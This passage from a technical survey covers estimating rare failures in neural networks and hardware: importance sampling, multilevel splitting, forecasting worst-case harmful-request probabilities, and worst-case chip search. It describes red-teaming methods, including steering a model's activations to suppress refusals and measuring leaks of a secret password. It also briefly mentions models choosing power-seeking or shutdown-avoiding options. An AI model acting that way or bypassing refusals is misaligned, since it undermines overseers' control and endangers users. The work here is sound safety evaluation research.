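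The estimate is correct on average for any Q that can produce every kind of failure, but a single estimate can still be far off if Q is poorly chosen. Suppose chips without the flaw also fail once in 1,000. The true failure probability is then 0.00105, 21 times as high as before. But 61% of the time, none of the roughly 500 unflawed chips in the simulation would fail, and the tester would again report about 0.00005. If one of them did fail, its weight would be 2, compared with 1/5,000 for a flawed chip, and the estimate would jump to about 0.002, twice the true value.

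### Learning from agents that fail more often

A good proposal requires some idea of where the failures are, which is hard to get when nobody has seen one. Uesato and colleagues got this idea from the training records of the system under test. They studied agents, programs that choose actions to reach a goal, in two simulated tasks. One agent drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell. After training for about 300,000 episodes, or runs, a typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall would require about 330,000 random episodes, more than the agent's training took.

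Earlier versions of the agents had failed much more often. Uesato and colleagues used those failures to train a network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track. To search for a failure, they drew many starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new draws. To estimate the failure probability, they used importance sampling, choosing starting conditions in proportion to their real probability times the square root of their predicted risk, which spreads the tests more widely than using the predicted risk itself.

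| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random | Episodes to find a failure, guided | Episodes to estimate p, random | Episodes to estimate p, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The search figures are medians over five agents. The estimation figures are the number of episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true probability 95% of the time. For the humanoid, the predictor cut the episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of about 3,100, but cut those needed to estimate the failure probability by a factor of only 34. The saving is smaller for estimation because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one.

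The estimates also helped developers choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. Guided testing found failures in the weaker versions, and the version chosen using it was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

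This approach relies on weak and strong agents failing in related ways. If the finished agent has a new kind of failure, the predictor may assign it a low probability, and the estimate will be too low for the same reason as in the unflawed chips example. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

### Multilevel splitting

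Multilevel splitting doesn't need a proposal chosen in advance. Instead it needs a score s that measures how close each variation came to causing a failure, with failure at s ≥ 0. For an image classifier, s can be how far the strongest rival answer is ahead of the network's original answer. The method divides one rare event into a chain of common ones, using rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to 0:

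P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0, given s ≥ L_K₋₁)

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted the method to neural networks. In their main experiment, they drew 10,000 random inputs and kept the 1,000 that came closest to failing. They copied these at random to get back to 10,000, then moved each copy by up to 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that took it outside the permitted range or further from failure than all of the 1,000 inputs they had kept. The result was a varied sample from the riskiest 10% of inputs. Another round gave a sample from the riskiest 1%, and so on until at least a tenth of the sample failed. If 30% of the sample fails after five rounds, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million.

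They tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The benchmark has 500 rules for the network, and exact verification had shown that permitted inputs can break 172 of them but not the other 328. Random testing with 10 billion inputs per rule found no violations for eight of the 172. Splitting found violations for all 172, typically in about three seconds per rule, compared with three minutes for random testing. Both methods correctly returned zero for the other 328. However, a zero from splitting does not prove that a rule is unbreakable, because the method stops and returns zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen cut-off.

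An estimated probability can also reveal changes that a yes-or-no verdict would miss. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier as it was trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 10% of the full range. It also became more robust to changes of up to 20%, but its robustness to changes of up to 30% began to fall after about 20 passes through the data.

Splitting works only if the score rises as a variation gets closer to failure. For the invented chip with two device errors, the sum of the errors would work well as a score, but accuracy would be useless because it does not change as the chip approaches failure. Uesato and colleagues decided against splitting because each of their runs showed only whether the agent had failed. The small random steps may also miss a group of failures with no near-failures around it. Webb and colleagues add that the method may be unsuitable when there is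 a capable attacker, who could use a harmful input too rare for splitting to find.

Text poses a further problem because prompts cannot be changed in small random steps. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the steps to 200 random numbers, which it converts into a prompt of 40 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. The conversion uses the numerical representations of tokens inside another, usually small, language model. The method needs only the tested model's answers, so it works on models whose weights are secret.

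They estimated how often a model would produce at least 20,000 tokens in response to one of these prompts, which wastes a lot of computation. The estimate was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 after 1,900 prompts, and 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort after 3,700. Testing Claude on 3,700 random prompts would have produced about one such answer. For ten models with public weights, the estimates on the same kind of prompt ranged from 0.13% to 100%.

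The prompts are artificial, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The estimates also depended heavily on which model built the prompts. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano, the estimate was 0.93% with prompts from a small Qwen model and 54.5% with prompts from Nemotron Nano itself. In four comparisons with random testing, the average of five splitting runs fell within the Clopper-Pearson interval. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those comparisons covered.

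### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a benchmark for checking estimates of very small probabilities. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial kinds of input, such as random strings of Python code or Spanish words. The task was to estimate how often a given token would be the model's most likely next token. To find the true frequencies, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs of each kind. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method the equivalent of 65,536 model runs per token.

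They compared two families of method:

- Importance sampling looks for inputs that produce the token. One version changes how often each input token appears, according to its average effect on the target's score. Another takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can also find combinations of tokens that work only together.
- Activation extrapolation doesn't look for such inputs. It runs the model on ordinary inputs and records its activations, the numbers that the model computes internally. It then fits a distribution to them and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token. The better version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine any first part with any second part, so 65,536 real samples give 4.3 billion artificial ones.

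Both importance-sampling methods did better than both extrapolation methods. The simpler extrapolation method, which fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. The normal calculation for C's losses has the same weakness.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because some failures are practically impossible to find by searching. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers.

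Their main score penalised underestimates more than overestimates. With p as the true probability and p̂ as the estimate, it was

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, so the score favours methods that err on the high side. Wu and Hilton also tried the squared error on a logarithmic scale, which penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, and got essentially the same results. Under either score, an estimate of zero receives an infinite penalty. Importance sampling often returns zero when it finds no suitable input, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. In practice, a tester would not have those probabilities to fit the curve.

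Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the score with one that stays finite at zero, which made the adjustment unnecessary. The new score also has a setting for how much more heavily it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. They used it to test a new method that applies multilevel splitting to the activations instead of the text. The method fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs. It then moves a population of artificial activations, level by level, towards activations that make the target token the top choice.

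On the same benchmark, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models when underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's better extrapolation method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older extrapolation method did better than the new one because the older method tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, so its lead in the original study probably came partly from the adjustment.

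Parulekar and Liu also point out that the "true" probabilities are estimates. A token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 2³² inputs, so its measured frequency has a standard error of about 48%. Splitting in activation space may create artificial activations that no possible text would produce. Both studies cover only single tokens from small models, whereas a serious failure would usually take a longer answer or a series of actions.

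### Rare answers to one query

Another kind of rare failure occurs because a model's answers are sampled at random. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that a sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. They first generated each model's answer by choosing the most likely token at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers per request. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

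| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one predictable answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look about equally safe. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to nearly three times as many requests as Phi-4. The second comparison is more relevant when users can easily repeat a request, but the judge may have made mistakes, and it had many chances to do so with that many answers.

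Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew answers from an unsafe version of the same model, made by adding a fixed pattern to its activations that makes refusals less likely. They could also mix its token probabilities with the original model's, or switch back to the original model partway through an answer. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the sampling procedure that produced it. The estimates matched those from random sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so most outside testers could not use it on a commercial model.

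### Forecasting the worst query

Even with the elicitation probability of every test query, a developer still has to allow for worse queries that will arrive after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast them without searching for failures. It has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries, for example 1,000.
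2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities, so that one in a million and one in a billion are clearly different.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S(ψ), the fraction of all queries that would score higher, and fit the straight line log S(ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and convert this back to a probability.

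The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. For many distributions, log S becomes nearly linear at high scores.

Suppose the line gives the worst query in 100 a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Because the line is straight in ψ, each further tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent by 1.5 again. The forecast probability is therefore 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for the worst query in 10,000, 1.7% for the worst in 100,000, and 6.5% for the worst in a million. A model that looked safe on 1,000 queries would have a fairly high chance of failing on its worst query after release.

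Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for each and used small samples of these to forecast the results for larger ones. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, instead of sampling whole answers. They forecast three quantities:

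- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- *Aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once.

The baseline was a log-normal forecast, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores using their mean and standard deviation. It therefore predicts extreme queries from typical ones. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

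| Quantity | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line was better on all three. Its advantage was by far the largest on behaviour frequency, where a moderate error in the tail becomes a very large error in how often queries cross a threshold. It also underestimated the worst-query risk less often, in 34% of cases compared with 72% for the log-normal forecast. An unbiased method would be too low about half the time, so the line tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error.

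An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, which means that most forecasts were decent but a minority were too inaccurate to use.

The aggregate forecasts deserve as much attention as the worst-query forecasts because many tiny risks can add up to a likely failure, as in the example of a million queries a day. Jones and colleagues found that the aggregate risk in their data could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

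They also ran a smaller test closer to real use, in which they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere in them. The forecasts correctly predicted whether some query would have an elicitation probability above 0.5 75% of the time. In another test, they varied the standing instructions given to a model and forecast how likely it was to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The average error for individual questions was 0.05 in probability, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal forecast. But when they averaged the model's choices over sets of ten questions, or summarised them in similar ways, the two methods did about equally well.

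The method assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the test sets, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running a billion queries. The line depends on ten scores, so a different random sample of test queries can change it considerably.

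### Later tests of the forecast

Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast. They had a language model reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, estimated the elicitation probability of every version, and used 30% of the versions to forecast the worst results among the rest. The forecasts were close, but this was a much easier test than forecasting for a deployment, because the set being forecast was only 2.3 times the size of the set used to make the forecasts, and rewordings of the same request could fall into both.

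In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took prompts that people had sent to a chatbot and that were marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply to each would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights.

They trace the errors to three causes. The first is random variation in the ten highest scores, which on average makes the fitted line too steep and the forecast too high. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only a third of their forecasts were too low. The second is curvature in the real tail, which can make a straight-line forecast too high or too low. The third, and most dangerous, is a rare kind of query missing from the test set. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful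 request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. The ten highest test scores then come only from ordinary prompts, and no method that uses only those scores can correct for the missing kind. Extrapolation from ordinary cases also failed in a study of optical devices, discussed in the coverage of hardware below.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, used the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. In their main language-model experiment, the model had to keep a password secret. Each test set had 44 prompts and each deployment had 891. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test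 set had about a 13% chance of containing one, while a deployment had a 94% chance.

Training a model to make its failures easier to forecast can also make them more likely. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error on new passwords fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked any training signal that would raise a prompt's risk. With this restriction, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest leak probability became negligible. Ordinary safety training on the same prompts lowered the leak probability about as much but reduced the forecast error by a factor of less than 6.

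On the toxic prompts, a version of the training meant to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The largest model trained had 8 billion weights. The training also needs large sets of scored prompts of the kinds the model will receive after release, so it may not help with kinds that nobody has anticipated.

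## Searching for the worst permitted variation in hardware

Random tests and forecasts depend on which variations the tester happens to draw. Worst-case search instead uses an optimiser to look for the permitted variation that harms performance most, however unlikely it is. In hardware, tolerances define which variations are permitted, because a part is acceptable if its errors stay within stated limits.

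### How chips change a network's weights

Two kinds of error change the weights that an analogue chip stores in its memory devices. Fabrication flaws make each device slightly different from its neighbours, and each device settles at a slightly different conductance each time it is written.

Manufacturers limit these errors with write-verify. The programming equipment writes a value and reads it back, sending another pulse and checking again until the conductance is close enough to its target. Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, cite a result that write-verify can keep weights within 3% of their targets and the average loss of accuracy below half a percentage point. Although this average loss is small, they searched for the worst chip that write-verify would still accept.

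With d as the list of weight errors and g(d) as accuracy, the search problem is

minimise g(d), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ 0.03 for every weight i

Accuracy has no useful derivative for an optimiser to follow, so Yan and colleagues replaced it with a smoother quantity based on the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of its strongest rival. The aim is to remove the correct answer's lead on as many images as possible. They minimised

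c × (sum of leads) + (largest weight error − 0.03)

A larger c puts more weight on doing damage and less on keeping the errors small, so they looked for the largest c that kept every error within 0.03. The search takes about as much computation as training the network.

### Errors that 100,000 random chips missed

The table compares accuracy under the search with accuracy on 100,000 random chips and under an attack from security research that looks for small weight errors that cause wrong answers. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten categories each, Tiny ImageNet has 200 and ImageNet has 1,000.

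| Network and images | Nominal | Worst of 100,000 random chips | Attack | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.12% | 97.34% | 13.44% | 7.35% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31% | 60.12% | 10.00% | 4.27% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14% | 88.77% | 10.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23% | 25.33% | 0.50% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75% | 43.98% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59% | 66.43% | 0.10% | 0.06% |

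The attack mostly reduced the networks to random guessing, while the search made nearly every answer wrong. The search was much faster than random testing, taking between 6 minutes and three days per network compared with between 15 hours and 218 days. Qin and colleagues, restating these results in 2026, note that the average can appear to have converged after 100,000 runs while the sample still misses the worst failures by a wide margin.

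An invented example shows why random testing is bad at finding the worst case. Suppose an output adds up 10,000 weights, each with an independent error anywhere between −0.03 and 0.03. The errors mostly cancel, so the shift in the output has a standard deviation of only 1.7, and the largest shift in 100,000 random chips would typically be about 8. The largest possible shift is 300, which occurs when every error has its maximum size and the same sign. The chance that all 10,000 errors are positive, whatever their sizes, is about one in 10^3,010.

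The worst LeNet chip read most digits as a 1, and it was also more confident when it was wrong. Its confidence, meaning the share of the total score it assigned to its chosen answer, averaged 0.90 for wrong answers and 0.47 for right ones. A system that sent only low-confidence answers to a person for checking would therefore miss most of these errors.

Search is less useful for choosing between networks. On ImageNet, the worst of 100,000 random chips is much more accurate for VGG-16 than for ResNet-18, but the search reduces the accuracy of both to almost zero. Yan and colleagues concluded that deeper networks are more vulnerable, partly because ResNet-18 fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and the shallower ConvNet to 4.27%. *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, their 2023 extension of this work, reports a faster search that gave 2.03% for ResNet-18 and 1.51%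 for ConvNet, reversing the order. The lower ConvNet figure also shows that the original search had not found the worst chip for that network.

### Verifying only the weights that matter

Write-verify is slow because the equipment has to check devices one at a time. Programming a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 this way can take more than a week, according to *SWIM* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2022). The paper proposes selective write-verify, which checks only the weights whose errors would do the most harm.

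To find these weights, they use the second derivative of the loss f, which measures how sharply the loss curves as a weight changes. Training stops where the first derivatives are close to zero, so an error Δwᵢ in one weight increases the loss by about

½ × (∂²f/∂wᵢ²) × (Δwᵢ)²

In LeNet, the second derivative of the loss with respect to a weight had a correlation of 0.83 with the drop in accuracy when that weight was wrong. The weight's size predicted this drop poorly. All the second derivatives can be computed in one pass through the network, similar to the pass that computes first derivatives.

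The equipment first writes every weight without checking it. It then verifies the most sensitive 5%, measures the chip's accuracy, and continues with the next 5% until the accuracy is high enough. At a low level of device error, the average accuracy of LeNet was 97.96% without verification and 98.58% with full verification. Selective verification reached 98.49% with a tenth of the write cycles. Verifying the largest weights instead gave 98.20% with the same number of cycles.

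Selective verification also reduced the standard deviation between chips from 0.31 points to 0.08, the same as full verification, so it probably helps poor chips as well as average ones. Qin and colleagues present it as a response to worst-case failures, but these results don't show that it prevents them. The ranking treats each weight's error separately, whereas the worst chip combines small errors in many weights. The errors in unverified weights also no longer have a guaranteed limit, so the worst permitted chip could be worse than before.

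### Training with right-censored noise

Another approach is to make the network less sensitive. In noise training, a developer adds random errors, usually drawn from a normal distribution, to the weights at each training step so that the network learns to work despite them. In their study of 10,000 simulated chips, Yan and colleagues used right-censored noise instead. They drew each error from a normal distribution but replaced any value above a threshold with the threshold itself. This caps only the positive errors, so the average error is slightly negative.

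They aimed to raise the 1st-percentile accuracy, which only the worst 1% of chips fall below. The best noise strength depends on the network, so they trained three copies at different strengths. After each pass through the data, they kept the copy with the best 1st-percentile accuracy and narrowed the range of strengths around that copy's strength. The table shows the results for LeNet on MNIST. Each memory device stores one of four levels, and the device error is a standard deviation, given as a share of the gap between two levels.

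| Device error | No noise in training | Normal noise | Right-censored noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.72% | 95.59% | 95.99% |
| 20% | 19.81% | 66.04% | 77.82% |
| 30% | 8.58% | 23.09% | 38.51% |
| 40% | 6.05% | 10.38% | 17.94% |

Right-censored noise improved on normal noise by up to 15.42 points for LeNet and, on CIFAR-10, by up to 25.09 points for a VGG-8 network and 26.01 for ResNet-18. LeNet's largest gain came at a device error of 30%, where 1% of chips still had an accuracy below 39%. At a device error of 10%, where the chips worked well, the gain was 0.4 points, less than the 0.9-point margin of error on a single estimate. The most useful gain was probably at a device error of 15%, from 87.60% to 90.58%.

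The theory behind the method is less convincing than the results. Yan and colleagues argue that a steep slope in the loss at the trained weights improves accuracy at the low percentiles, and that noise must have a non-zero average to produce that slope. But for a given loss and curvature, a steeper slope makes large losses more likely when errors are normally distributed. Left-censored noise also has a non-zero average, so by their argument it should work about as well as the noise they chose, yet its 1st-percentile accuracy was at least 8.76 points lower.

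A higher percentile doesn't guarantee a better worst case. In their 2023 extension, Yan and colleagues combined right-censored noise with adversarial training, perturbing the weights instead of the images. At a device error of 10%, the worst accuracy they could find for ConvNet was 12.20% with ordinary training, 34.16% with right-censored noise and 56.05% with the combination. At 30%, these fell to 1.51%, 4.30% and 10.13%. These results are hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper, where adversarial training alone gave ConvNet a worst accuracy of 67.09% at what appears to be the same tolerance.

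### An optical processor with 32 tolerances

A network has thousands or millions of weights, so the worst combination of independent errors is extremely unlikely. In *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied hardware with far fewer sources of error. They simulated a Fourier neural operator, a network that learns to predict the solutions of physical equations. It does this partly by adjusting the spatial frequencies in its input. A lens separates light into spatial frequencies, so optical hardware could do this part of the calculation quickly and with little energy.

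The simulated processor has four optical layers with eight settings each, including the position of a mask, the focus and tilt of the optics, and how much neighbouring pixels blur into one another. Each of the 32 settings has a tolerance, and a processor meets the specification if every setting is within its tolerance. Roy and colleagues chose tolerances they considered representative, but did not calibrate them to real hardware. They also did not build or measure any processor.

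They trained 120 models, using six training methods and five random seeds on each of four tasks. The tasks were to predict flow through a porous material, the swirling motion of a fluid, flow in a cavity with a moving lid, and conditions inside a heat exchanger. For each model, they tested 1,000 random devices, drawing every setting uniformly from its range. They also searched for the worst device with several optimisers, some using the derivatives of the error and others only its value. The searches used 64 test samples, and the final comparison used the rest.

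The device found by the search had a larger error than all 1,000 random devices in every model. Its error was 1.08 to 3.10 times that of the worst of 200 random devices (median 1.79), and 1.06 to 2.71 times that of the worst of 1,000 (median 1.63). In the heat-exchanger models trained on random devices, the error averaged 0.351% on the nominal device, 0.438% on the worst of 200 random devices, and 1.18% on the device found by the search. Someone who tested only the 200 random devices would estimate that variation adds about a quarter to the error, but a permitted device could more than triple it.

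In the main comparison, every device had the same small fixed flaws, such as errors in individual pixels, to isolate the effect of the 32 settings. With new flaws, the settings found by the search still had a larger average error than the worst of 200 random devices in 116 of 120 models. In the other four, the flaws mattered about as much as the settings.

### More random tests and tail fits

The search evaluated 16,256 devices per model, which could explain part of the gap. Roy and colleagues therefore gave random testing the same number of evaluations on 24 models. The error found by the search was still 1.21 to 2.26 times that of the device chosen by uniform sampling. Spreading the samples more evenly over the permitted ranges hardly helped, with ratios of 1.19 to 2.16. Testing random corners, where every setting is at one end of its range, worked better and came within 10% of the searched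 error in 8 of the 24 models.

The researchers sampled up to 100,000 random devices for one model on each task. On the samples used for the search, the worst of these devices had only 47% to 68% of the error of the device found by the search. Because no random device was as bad as that one, the researchers used a Clopper-Pearson limit to put the probability of drawing such a device under uniform sampling below 0.0037%.

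Roy and colleagues give a rough formula for why more samples help so little. If the error is a sum of equal contributions from K settings, the worst device exceeds the mean error by about

√(3K / (2 ln N))

times as much as the worst of N random devices does. For 32 settings, the factor is 3.0 for 200 devices and 2.6 for 1,000. Halving the factor for 1,000 devices would take about a trillion. They offer the formula only as intuition, since real contributions are neither equal nor simply additive.

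A tester could instead try to forecast the worst device from the 100,000 errors. Roy and colleagues fitted a standard extreme-value distribution to the largest errors, but for two of the four tasks, the distribution's upper limit was lower than an error the search had found on a permitted device. Like the forecasts of a language model's worst query, the fit was based only on ordinary cases.

Engineers can also misjudge which devices are worst. For many of the models trained on random devices, the worst device had less blur than the nominal one and almost perfectly aligned masks. A tester who checked only the most blurred and misaligned devices would have missed these devices. The models may have adapted to blur during training.

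The average was also a poor guide to how tight the tolerances should be. In nine models, Roy and colleagues widened every tolerance from 0.25 to 2 times its standard width. The mean error of random devices rose by a factor of 1.04 to 1.75, while the worst error found by search rose by a factor of 2.6 to 8.1. An engineer who looked only at the mean could therefore choose cheaper parts with looser tolerances without noticing how much worse some permitted devices had become.

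### When only the search exceeded a limit

For the heat exchanger, Roy and colleagues also measured the error in the mean pressure over a cross-section of the tube. In 11 of 39 models, this error stayed below 1% of the mean pressure on all 1,000 random devices but exceeded 1% on the device found by the search. These models also passed the 59-test Wilks rule, which is common in nuclear safety analysis. The rule worked correctly, because it covers only the 95th percentile of the error. The 1% limit was an illustration, not a real safety limit, and a different limit would change the number of such models.

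They found these devices by searching specifically for pressure errors. In an earlier comparison, for 6 of 30 models, the device with the largest overall error had a smaller pressure error than the worst random device. A search therefore has to target the quantity that matters to the user.

### Six ways to train the optical models

One training method, the hardware-aware baseline, included the small fixed flaws but kept the 32 settings at their nominal values. Two others used random devices from the start, one with ordinary masks and one with smoother masks. The remaining three started from the random-device model with ordinary masks and trained it further on more random devices, on a mixture of random and searched devices, or with sharpness-aware training, which favours weights that can change slightly without much effect on the loss. The table gives mean errors over five seeds.

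| Training | Porous flow, nominal | Porous flow, worst of 200 | Porous flow, searched | Heat exchanger, nominal | Heat exchanger, worst of 200 | Heat exchanger, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed flaws only | 1.58% | 7.58% | 10.7% | 0.243% | 3.55% | 4.82% |
| Random devices | 2.46% | 2.95% | 5.96% | 0.351% | 0.438% | 1.18% |
| Random devices, smooth masks | 3.02% | 3.62% | 6.99% | 0.523% | 0.635% | 1.22% |
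| Further training, random | 2.31% | 2.76% | 5.57% | 0.329% | 0.414% | 1.13% |
| Further training, mixture | 2.03% | 2.45% | 4.35% | 0.327% | 0.406% | 0.952% |
| Further training, sharpness-aware | 2.20% | 2.96% | 5.09% | 0.437% | 0.531% | 1.38% |

The models trained only with fixed flaws had the lowest nominal errors and by far the highest searched errors. Random testing already revealed most of this weakness, so search added less than it did for the other models. The ratio of the searched error to the worst random error therefore does not measure robustness, since a model can have a low ratio because its random errors are also high.

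Training on the mixture gave the lowest searched error for all 20 combinations of task and seed. Compared with further training on random devices alone, it reduced the searched error by an average of 13% to 44%, depending on the task. It also did best against search methods not used in training. The comparison favours it somewhat, because searching for devices during training took extra computation. For porous flow, sharpness-aware training had a higher worst-of-200 error than further training on random devices but a lower searched error, so the choice of test can change which method looks better.

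### Upper limits from formal verification

The worst device found by a search gives only a lower bound on the largest possible error, because a better search might find a worse device. Formal verification calculates an upper bound, which no permitted device can exceed. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) applied it to small analogue networks in which manufacturing variations change how the transistors behave.

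They first simulated a single artificial neuron and found that two of more than 50 transistor parameters explained most of the variation in its output. For each of the 64 possible weight values, they fitted a polynomial that gives the actual weight as a function of these two parameters, plus a small term for everything else. They then calculated a set containing every output that the first layer could produce for a given input, and passed this set through the remaining layers in turn. If every output in the final set gives the correct answer, no parameter values in the chosen range can cause a mistake on that input.

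For a convolutional network on MNIST, this took 3.4 seconds per image, while 1,000 random circuit simulations took more than 23 hours. The verified accuracy, which is the share of inputs with a proven correct answer, falls as the range of parameters widens, measured here in standard deviations from nominal.

| Network | Nominal accuracy | Verified, 1 standard deviation | Verified, 2 | Verified, 3 |
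|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 98% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| Iris flowers | 92% | 88% | 83% | 48% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 87% | 78% | 71% | 59% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 93% | 81% | 64% | 28% |

A verified accuracy of 28% means that the worst circuit in the range gets at least 28% of the inputs right. Its true accuracy may be higher, because the calculated sets are larger than the true ones and some of the unproven inputs may always produce the correct answer. A search over the same two parameters would help show how much of the drop comes from actual errors.

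The guarantee also covers only the fitted model of the circuit. Between 0.5% and 2.2% of the simulated outputs fell outside the calculated sets, partly because some simulated circuits lay beyond the chosen range. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues left electrical noise and differences between individual devices to future work, so the proofs don't cover the independent errors that Yan and colleagues studied.

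Verification is much harder with more sources of error. Roy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the error of two of their porous-flow models. With tolerances at 0.5% of their standard width, the limit was at most 1.09 times the largest error they had found. At the full width, it was at least 600 million times the largest error found, which made it useless in practice.

The three kinds of test therefore support different conclusions, and a good result means something different for each.

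| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| None of 1,000 random devices exceeds the limit | At most about 0.3% of devices drawn the same way exceed it, with 95% confidence |
| A search finds a device over the limit | At least one permitted device exceeds it |
| A search finds no such device | One may still exist |
| Verification succeeds | No device in the modelled range exceeds the limit |
| Verification fails | The limit may or may not hold |

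### If nobody ever makes the worst device

The main objection to worst-case search is that the device it finds may never be manufactured. Yan and colleagues raised this objection against their own earlier work. In their 10,000-chip study, they wrote that the worst combination of errors, which has a probability below 10^-100, "can be safely ignored" in natural conditions, and they recommended percentile accuracy instead. Qin and colleagues also say such combinations may be too rare to be a useful engineering target. The objection is very strong for a chip with millions of independent errors and no attacker.

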